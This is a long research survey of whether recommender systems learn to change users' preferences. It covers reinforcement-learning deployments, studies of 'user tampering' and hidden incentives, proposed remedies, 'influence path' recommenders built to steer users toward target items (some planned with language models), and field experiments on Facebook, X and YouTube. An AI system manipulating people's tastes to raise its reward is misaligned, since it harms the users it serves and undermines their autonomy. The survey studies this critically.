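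Kuaishou compared the reinforcement learning system with an older automatic method of tuning the weights. After about 100 days, people in the reinforcement learning group were opening the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and the next-day return rate was up by 0.053%. Cai and colleagues say that a change of 0.01% in that rate is statistically significant on a service of this size. Kuaishou put the system into full use.

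Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, extended the period over which rewards are counted to the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator. Their system gets rewards when a viewer clicks on a creator's video, watches a good part of it, follows the creator, or sends a virtual gift, which costs the viewer money. Gifts occur in about 0.01% of the training examples, so the system relies on the more common steps to learn what leads up to them.

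From July to October 2024 the company tested this on the live-stream feed of Kwai, its app for markets outside China, with more than 20 million people in the treatment group. Revenue was 38.64% higher than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.43% to 60.31%. The number of people sending gifts each week rose by only 5.37%. If the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about a third more. The interval is wide for an experiment of this size, perhaps because a few heavy spenders account for much of the money.

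A second test, on Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024, raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, the same method had raised watch time per session more than sixfold over a conventional ranking model. Part of the gap arises because the live test compared the method with a mature product. The gap is still a reason for caution about research on preference change, nearly all of which relies on simulated users.

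### Why changing the user can pay

Suppose an app fills ten slots one after another and earns a point for each click. Item P gets a click with probability 0.5 and leaves the user unchanged. Item S gets a click with probability 0.3, but shifts the user's tastes so that suitable items afterwards get a click with probability 0.8. The expected totals are

P every time: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

S first, then items that suit the new tastes: 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5

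A system that looks only one step ahead picks P. Looking two or more steps ahead is enough to make it pick S, which earns 1.1 over two steps, compared with 1.0 for P. With no fixed end and a discount factor γ, S has the higher discounted total whenever γ is above 0.4.

This calculation has no term for manipulation or for what the user would think of the change. The totals are the same whether S is a beginner's guide to chess that starts a lifelong hobby or a conspiracy video that leaves the viewer wanting more of the same.

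A system has an incentive to change the user only if some change makes the user easier to satisfy and lasts long enough to make up for the clicks lost in causing it. The system also has to detect the effect in its data before it can act on it. That is hard if one video shifts people's tastes only slightly, or if the logs contain few cases of such a video followed by items that suit the new tastes.

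### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans give the problem a formal definition using a causal influence diagram, which shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow wherever one variable affects another. In the simplest diagram of a recommender, the recommendation affects the next state and the state determines the reward. The case of Alice and Bob shows that something is missing, because their hidden interests also affect what they click. What people read can in turn change their interests. Adding these arrows creates a second route to the reward:

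recommendation → the user's interests → later clicks → reward

In their terms, user tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's interests and doing so would raise its expected reward. A system *exploits* tampering if, in some state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend had recommendations not affected interests.

The diagram shows that the route exists, but whether a system gains by using it depends on quantities that no diagram includes. The second definition covers both the chess guide and the conspiracy video, so it identifies influence that the reward has selected for, whether or not that influence is harmful.

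To find out whether an ordinary algorithm would do this, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained one on simulated readers. It showed each reader 30 political articles in sequence, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each article from the opposing side raised a partisan reader's chance of later clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. This rule was crudely based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can harden opinions. The algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. It had access only to counts of what it had shown and what readers had clicked, not to the rule or the readers' opinions.

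For roughly the first quarter of the articles, the learned policy showed left-wing readers centrist and left-wing material, which revealed what kind of readers they were. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. For the remaining half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they now liked more than before. Right-wing readers got the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the rule did not affect, got recommendations close to their original tastes. The same phases appeared with partisan readers whose mix of tastes had not occurred in training.

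A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the articles and then stuck with the source that had done best. Polarising people therefore brought in few extra clicks, yet training repeatedly converged on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further reason for concern, because training can settle on a harmful strategy even when a much less harmful one would do nearly as well.

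The simulation is good evidence that a standard algorithm will find such a strategy when one exists and increases its reward. It provides little evidence about actual readers, because the researchers wrote the polarisation rule themselves.

### Whether a real platform has done this

No one appears to have shown publicly that a deployed recommender has learned to shift people's preferences because doing so raises its later reward. The tests at YouTube and Kuaishou measured engagement, return visits and revenue, all of which can rise because a system matches people with videos they already wanted or avoids boring them with five similar clips in a row. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, said that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured".

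A company could test whether myopic and long-horizon recommenders affect tastes differently by randomly assigning people to one or the other for several months, then giving both groups the same varied feed and comparing what they choose. A lasting difference would show that they do. It would be harder to show that the long-horizon system changed tastes because it was rewarded for doing so. The company would have to do something like what Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine, retraining the system on users whose interests recommendations cannot change and checking whether it makes different recommendations. That requires a good model of the users, which outsiders don't have and companies may not have either.

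Some deployed systems have short horizons, which is a reason to doubt that the effect is large. SlateQ optimises over a session, so it gets no reward for a taste that takes months to develop. Ie and colleagues say that very long horizons are often a problem for any reinforcement learning method. Kuaishou's gift system seems more likely to change its users, because its rewards follow a viewer from first click to paying supporter over many visits. But its results don't show whether viewers came to like the streamers more or the system got better at finding streamers they would have paid anyway.

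### Keeping the horizon short

The obvious way to remove the reward for changing the user is to reward the system only for the user's immediate response. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own outputs, as when a news feed drives away the readers who are hardest to predict. An incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the system learns as though the incentive were absent, and rewarding only the immediate response is one way to hide it.

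They tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Every step carries a fixed loss of half a point. Cooperating loses another half point immediately but adds one point at the next step, so always defecting scores −0.5 a step and always cooperating scores 0. A program trained only on its immediate reward should still defect every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

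Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and, at intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate did better over an interval and so tended to survive. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each program was still trained only on the immediate reward.

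A/B testing can form a similar loop. If a company keeps whichever myopic recommender has the best results after a month, the company favours any effect on users that improves those results within the month.

This can also happen without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last action, so the points earned by cooperating at one step arrived while it was cooperating at the next, and it wrongly credited them to the later action.

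Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the programs among copies of the environment so that one program's investment benefits the next program to arrive. In the simple games, this reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, except in some small populations. A company could do the equivalent by moving users between versions so often that no version gains from its own after-effects. But the company would then struggle to tell whether a version was slowly harming people.

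Context swapping did not work well in the toy news recommender, where readers became more interested in the top article's topic and used the service more or less often depending on how much they liked that article. Adding the outer loop improved predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. When compared at the same accuracy, the loop caused extra change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

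A short horizon also does not prevent changes that a system causes without an incentive to do so. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a short-horizon recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction as a long-horizon one, though less far.

### Leaving the shift out of the calculation

Another approach keeps the long horizon but does not reward the system for changing the user. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives to do this in 2022. The designer marks certain paths in the causal diagram as off limits, and training ignores any reward that comes through them.

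In the example of P and S, the system would value both items as though the user's tastes did not change. P would still earn 5.0 and S would earn 0.3 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.8, so the system would choose P. But if S had a 60% chance of an immediate click, the system would choose S even without counting its effect on the user's tastes, and those tastes would shift just as much as before. In a footnote, Krueger and colleagues also distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

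The calculation also needs an estimate of how the user would behave if the recommendations had not affected their interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a related proposal to model a person's preferences at the start and then reward the system for the engagement that model predicts, whatever the person clicks. If the person later becomes interested in politics through a friend, the model will be out of date and the feed will keep showing too little politics. But if the designers let clicks update the model, the system can influence the model by influencing the clicks. To avoid both problems, the designers would have to separate changes the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

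Kasirzadeh and Evans reject several other fixes borrowed from research on programs that tamper with their own reward functions. Those fixes assume that the hidden quantity the designer wants to protect does not affect what the system observes. In a recommender, that quantity is the user's interests, and clicks are useful to the system because they depend on those interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest keeping the part that predicts users' responses myopic and using long horizons only for the parts that serve other groups, such as the people who make the content.

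### Penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues try to measure how a recommender changes users' preferences and to penalize the system for that change. They train a model on past interactions to forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender that has not yet been deployed. They compare the forecast with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural shift, is the change that would occur if the user received random recommendations.

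The comparison asks how much a person would have enjoyed the same items with different preferences. The training objective becomes

E(current) + ν₁E(initial) + ν₂E(natural)

Each E is the engagement value of the items the user picked, judged by the preferences the user has now, had at the start, or would have had with random recommendations. The constants ν₁ and ν₂ weight the last two terms.

The idea was tested on simulated users whose choices became more predictable as their preferences approached certain points, so a recommender could get more reward by moving their preferences toward those points. The results below come from a version with full knowledge of how these users' preferences changed.

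| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender gave users the items they valued most, judged by the preferences they had acquired from using it. Judged by their initial preferences, the same items had slightly negative value. The added terms largely prevented this, but they reduced engagement by about 30%, to below the myopic recommender's level. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but a company would need a strong reason to accept that loss.

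When the researchers replaced full knowledge of users' preferences with estimates from behaviour, the ranking of the long-horizon systems with and without the added terms stayed the same. This matters because no company can observe its users' preferences directly. The method still assumes a known formula for how preferences turn into choices, and Carroll and colleagues admit that they designed the simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded.

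Choosing a safe shift is also difficult. Initial preferences are a poor standard for someone who has learned to love opera through a music app. Random recommendations are not neutral either, because they reflect the catalogue. If it is full of celebrity news, people's "natural" shift will be towards celebrity news. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

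### Recommenders designed to steer

Some researchers treat the ability to change people's tastes as a feature to build. In *Influential Recommender System*, Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) start with an item that a business wants a person to like and plan a series of recommendations, called an influence path, that leads to it. In their example, Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the target is the romance *The Notebook*. The path goes through *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, all directed by James Cameron. *Avatar* has a love story, so *Titanic* comes next, and *The Notebook* then looks like a natural suggestion.

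The model learns from the order in which people watched films or listened to artists, and takes the target into account at every step. It also learns an "impressionability" score for each person, which sets how strongly the target influences the path, so the model steers more impressionable people more aggressively.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model on existing records of film ratings and music listening, with randomly chosen targets. Within 20 steps, 25.9% of the film paths and 14.2% of the music paths reached the target. These figures assume that people accept every recommendation. The researchers used another recommender as a stand-in for the audience to estimate whether people's interest in the target would grow. That recommender was not very accurate. In the researchers' own check, its top 20 predictions included what people had actually chosen next 26% of the time for films and 5%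 for music.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, dropped the assumption that people accept everything. Their method can sit on top of an existing recommender and re-rank its items after each response:

score = chance that the user accepts the item × (item − user) · target

The item, the user and the target are each a list of numbers that describes tastes. The second part estimates how far accepting the item would move the user towards the target. This shift is a treatment effect, like those in uplift modelling, except that the outcome is the user's tastes.

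Suppose a viewer likes only comedy, written (1, 0), and the target is pure science fiction, (0, 1). Another comedy scores 0 because it wouldn't move the viewer toward the target. A science-fiction film gets 1 for movement, which is multiplied by a 10% chance of acceptance to give a score of 0.1. A science-fiction comedy at (0.7, 0.7) gets 0.7 for movement and has a 40% chance of acceptance, so it scores 0.28 and the method recommends it.

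In a 20-round simulation, users accepted 40% of these recommendations, compared with 56% from an ordinary recommender. Their interest in the target rose by 0.26 on a scale where a perfect match is 1, but hardly changed with the ordinary recommender. Bi and colleagues had programmed the simulated users to move a fifth of the way towards each item they accepted. The scoring formula assumes the same kind of movement, so the test was bound to favour the method.

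The stated purpose of this work varies. Zhu and colleagues mention promoting new products, while Bi and colleagues want to free people from feeds that narrow their interests. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards meant to polarise or depolarise their users politically. Sparr wanted to warn about a future risk and did not claim that such manipulation was happening, or even that it was possible with current models of users. The mathematics is much the same for all these purposes, and none of the methods lets users help choose the target.

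Language models have made the paths easier to plan. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation*, gave versions of GPT a person's viewing history and a target film, and asked for at least five films to connect them, each closely related to the next. The models needed no further training. One path began with the thriller *Frequency*, went through *Paths of Glory* and *Dr. Strangelove*, which share a director and the theme of war, and then through several satires and comedies to Charlie Chaplin's *The Great Dictator*.

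The instructions required every path to reach its target, so the model's 100% success rate doesn't measure influence. Other language models, acting as users, mostly rated its paths as more acceptable and more coherent than those from the 2022 system. Three volunteers with experience in information retrieval also compared paths from the two methods, and preferred the language model's in 64% to 84% of cases. The volunteers judged lists made for other people, so the test could not show whether someone who watched the films in order would come to want the last one.

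## Since 2020: field experiments on what feeds do to opinions and habits

Simulated users can't show how real people respond to a change in their feeds, so researchers have also run field experiments. The best-known series began with the 2020 US presidential election.

### The 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta agreed to run a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram with 17 academics, who published the first results in July 2023. One of these, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a feed with the newest posts at the top would be less divisive than Meta's ranking, as critics such as Frances Haugen had argued (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Randomly chosen volunteers got a chronological feed for three months from late September 2020, while the others kept the usual one. About 23,000 people on Facebook and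 21,000 on Instagram took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

People used the chronological feed less. The volunteers were keener users than most, and those with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user. With the chronological feed they spent only 37% more, which works out at about a fifth less time. The project team's own summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), also reports how the content changed:

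| Type of content | Usual share on Facebook | Change with chronological feed | Usual share on Instagram | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

These changes are relative. The remedy raised untrustworthy content on Facebook from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, while removing a good deal of rudeness.

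Attitudes did not detectably change. The surveys covered political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The experiment was large enough to detect a shift in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.03 would move someone in the middle of the range past about one other person in a hundred.)

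A second experiment changed whose posts people saw. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how far Facebook's American users lived in "filter bubbles", seeing only views like their own. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from the opposite side. About a fifth of the platform's 231 million monthly US users, or over 40 million people, got more than three quarters of their content from their own side. Explicitly political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

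Nyhan and colleagues then moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of half of 23,377 volunteers for three months. On a typical day, someone in this group saw 92 such posts out of 255, compared with 143 out of 267 in the control group. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than posts from the other side did. People also became more likely to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

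Other parts of the project gave similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut the political news people saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but did not significantly change polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that, in an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, removing political ads for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. In July 2026, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* that cutting exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% had no measurable effect either, even on people who had seen a lot of it.

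Nyhan and colleagues suggest some ordinary reasons for these results. Most people see little about politics in their feeds and get most of their political information elsewhere. Opinions may also be especially hard to change in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign.

### Meta's role and its emergency settings

Meta could reject an experiment only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not block a result. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over analysis and wording. But Meta employees were among the co-authors, and Meta controlled all other changes to the feed during the experiments.

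That mattered because Meta changed the feed while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures, which altered the ordinary algorithmic feed, the baseline for the chronological one.

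Bagchi and colleagues, using another set of data from Meta, found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. Much of that gap may therefore have come from temporary measures. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first counts links to news outlets and the second counts posts from accounts with a record of misinformation. The temporary measures also overlapped with only part of the experiment, and the public doesn't know exactly when most of them started or what each one did.

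This is a serious objection to the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm and doesn't show what the normal version would have done. It is a weaker objection to the findings on attitudes. If a 70% cut in untrustworthy content made no measurable difference to anyone's views, the emergency measures probably weren't hiding a large effect of that content.

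Bagchi and colleagues also raise a more general problem. The academics had to register their plans in advance, but a platform can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone. A company that knows researchers are studying it could temporarily improve its feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments removed the algorithm, or some of its content, from the feeds of people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

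Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers compared people who had started on the same feed, so they could estimate the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. The effects below are in standard deviations. All those in the first column except the last are statistically significant, and none in the second column are.

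| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current events together | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

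A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person at the median past about 5% of the others. On one measure, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

To find out what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, since the sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but their share hardly differed. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from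 21.5% to 27.3%.

Gauthier and colleagues think that turning the algorithm off doesn't undo the effects of turning it on because the algorithm changes whom people follow. For example, it shows someone a post from an activist they have never heard of, and they like it and follow the account. If they later go back to a chronological feed, they still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows the accounts they follow.

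The data fit this account. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithm ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers then compared both groups' chronological feeds, including feeds that people were not using but could have opened. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

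If this is right, it could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. By 2020 their volunteers had presumably already found the accounts the algorithm could offer, and the chronological feed kept showing those accounts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because neither switch on X affected partisanship or affective polarization, and the two studies therefore agree on the latter. The views that did change on X were about particular events and priorities, and such views may be easier to change.

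The result also has weaknesses. The estimate for switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people, and its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways that affect how they respond to the algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits made little difference, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they did not measure. Most of the change seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, which would have been the most direct test of whether its effects last.

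### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes almost everything at once, adding some kinds of harmful content and removing others. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in the experiment they report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025.

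They built a browser extension that intercepted a person's feed on X and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes. These included hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. If a post expressed at least four of the eight, the software flagged it. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The extension then rearranged the feed before it appeared on the screen, adding a delay of about three seconds. (The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used browser extensions in a similar way to test rankings proposed by outside teams.)

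The ten-day study ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, one treatment group had flagged posts pushed far down the feed, which cut the number they saw by 91%. Another had extra flagged posts from their own side added, which raised the number by 23%. Each treatment group had its own control group.

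The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 points (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 points (95% interval 0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party have recently taken about three years to cool by 2.11 points. The ratings in the experiment changed within a week and may have changed back the next week, but the researchers did not follow participants long enough to find out.

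Participants also answered short questions inside the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. Those who saw more rated both higher by about as much. These effects were gone by the final survey. About three quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

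Both intervals come close to zero, and somewhat oddly, a 23% increase had about as large an effect as a 91% cut, possibly because the estimates are imprecise. But two separate experiments gave results in opposite directions, as predicted, which is better evidence than either alone.

The contrast with Facebook probably has a lot to do with how much each experiment changed the feed. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, uncivil content fell only from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%, a drop of about one post a day. Piccardi and colleagues moved down a mean of 85 hostile posts a day per person (the median was 22). They also excluded the quarter of applicants who had little politics in their feeds, so the effect on a typical user would probably be smaller.

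The reranking had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. A platform could apparently make such a change without losing much engagement, although a study of this size could have missed a drop large enough to matter to a company.

### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

These experiments all tested how people respond to a feed, but a feed also adjusts to what people do, and an experiment in China suggests that this can reverse the effect of a well-meant change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a campaign on a short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. The company asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips of under half a minute telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

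The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. For a random 10% of users, the app made one change to its ranking formula:

score of a reminder = usual score + b

The company did not disclose the size of the bonus b. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received a reminder. Even with the bonus, a reminder appeared only if it ranked above other videos, so many people in the treatment group never got one. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, of which the campaign directly changed at most one.

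Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, which was meant to reduce use, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall.

Only 18.5% of the treatment group had received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still come across the clips in the ordinary way. If the whole difference in late-night use came from the extra 16% who received a reminder, their use must have risen by about 93%. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected if the bonus worked as designed.

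The increase outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks. Late-night use was 3.6% to 6.9% higher throughout the eight weeks after the bonus ended, when the app no longer promoted the reminders.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had learned from the responses to the clips. If the system has little evidence that someone likes celebrities, it rarely shows them any, so it gets few responses that could correct its mistake. When the bonus puts a celebrity in the feed and the person watches to the end, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends related videos. The person enjoys those too and stays up later. The campaign worked like the exploration bonus in Yahoo's bandit, except that nobody had intended the system to explore.

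The researchers had no access to the model, so they looked for signs of learning in its recommendations. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. Books and cars took up smaller shares. The categories that gained most tended to be those the system had recommended to fans of celebrity videos before the experiment. This is what one would expect if the system had updated its estimates of people's tastes.

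Another possibility is that the clips worked as advertisements, making viewers keener on celebrities and similar entertainment. If so, people should have become more likely to watch recommended videos mainly in categories close to celebrity content, but the increase appeared in nearly every category, with no clear link to celebrities. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not touch, stayed the same, so people had probably not become more attached to the app in general. Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully exclude this.

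Some of the other evidence is thin. The theory predicts the largest changes for people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system would have been least sure about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. The results might also have a simpler explanation. The app ranks videos partly by time of day, so people who had got into the habit of staying up might see more games and anime just because they were watching at 3 a.m. The company could settle the matter by repeating the campaign while preventing the recommender from learning from some users' responses to the reminders.

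The increase in viewing was found in a large randomised comparison and is much more certain than the explanation for it. The explanation matters to anyone trying to improve a feed, because people also respond to warnings, labels and public-health videos, and a system trained to increase viewing may use those responses to do so.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Many people have worried that YouTube leads viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. This is hard to test because someone who watches a lot of extreme videos may have been led to them or may have gone looking for them.

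For a 2024 paper, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues had programs replay the viewing histories of real people, so that YouTube would treat each program as that person. From a certain point, some programs kept copying what the person had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the programs that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen. The difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan material.

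This counts against the idea that recommendations were the main thing pulling people towards the extremes, at least in the years after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, but it is weak evidence about earlier years. Because the method uses a program instead of human viewers, it also measures only what YouTube offers, not how watching it affects people's opinions.

In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues tested whether video recommendations change people's opinions, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on policy views, even when they were more lopsided than usual, but each participant used the site only briefly. Gauthier and colleagues also cite several studies of Google's search engine that found little evidence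 of filter bubbles.

### What short trials can miss

The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or a little under 0.03 a year. That yearly rise is about the smallest effect the Facebook experiments could reliably detect, so the researchers might have missed it if a change of feed had increased polarization in a few weeks by as much as it normally grows in a year.

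Small effects may also add up over years of use, or they may fade, as the late-night viewing in China partly did. A three-month trial is too short to show which. It also can't remove any effects of earlier use, as Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge. They compared people who had joined Facebook recently with those who had joined long ago, and found no evidence that the two groups responded differently.

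A trial that changes one person's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged. A volunteer with a chronological feed still has friends, relatives and favourite commentators who use the algorithm and write posts that do well on it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that an algorithm changes what people produce, which then appears in chronological feeds too. If Polish parties did turn negative after Facebook's 2018 change, their posts would have reached both the treatment and control groups of any later experiment.

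*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a small news site built to study how one reader's behaviour affects the next reader's feed. Each click earned an article one point, and articles with more points moved up the list. In one version, an article earned another 100 points if the reader also highlighted it, an action that stood for liking or sharing. That version also had separate rankings for readers on the left, in the centre and on the right.

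Suppose a click earns an article 1 point and a highlight earns it 100. Ten moderate left-wing readers click on a mild article without highlighting it, giving it 10 points. Then one strongly left-wing reader clicks on a fiercer article and highlights it, giving it 101. The next moderate reader on the left finds the fiercer article at the top. People with strong views tend to highlight more, so their choices shape what moderates see. In experiments with hundreds of participants, this ranking system led people to choose more extreme and more divided news than one that counted only clicks and gave everyone the same ranking. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read and did not test whether it changed their opinions.

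In the Chinese experiment, the app trained its model on data from all its users, so the treatment group's data could also have altered the control group's feeds. That would have made the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true effect.

A short trial could miss a real effect for these reasons, but they are not evidence that one exists, since they would apply equally if feeds had no lasting influence on anyone's politics. Some broader evidence suggests that social media is not the main cause of American polarization. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and it fell in several other countries that also took up social media.

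A better test would follow people from the day they join a platform, or change the feed for whole towns at once so that friends and local politicians are affected together. It would need to last for years and record every other change the company made to its ranking during that time.

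## Does this influence harm autonomy?

Field experiments can measure how much a feed influences people, but not whether that influence wrongs them. An opinion shift of 0.12 standard deviations looks the same in the data whether people were persuaded by a good argument or gave in to repetition. Critics who think the influence is wrong often say it harms autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to choose and act on motives they would endorse on reflection.

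### Four ways to get a click

The program in Burr and colleagues' framework earns its reward from what the user does, and they set out four ways it could get the user to do it. They model the user as someone who picks the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here a is one of the user's options and s is a possible outcome. P(s | a) is how likely the user thinks s is if they choose a, and U is how much they would value s.

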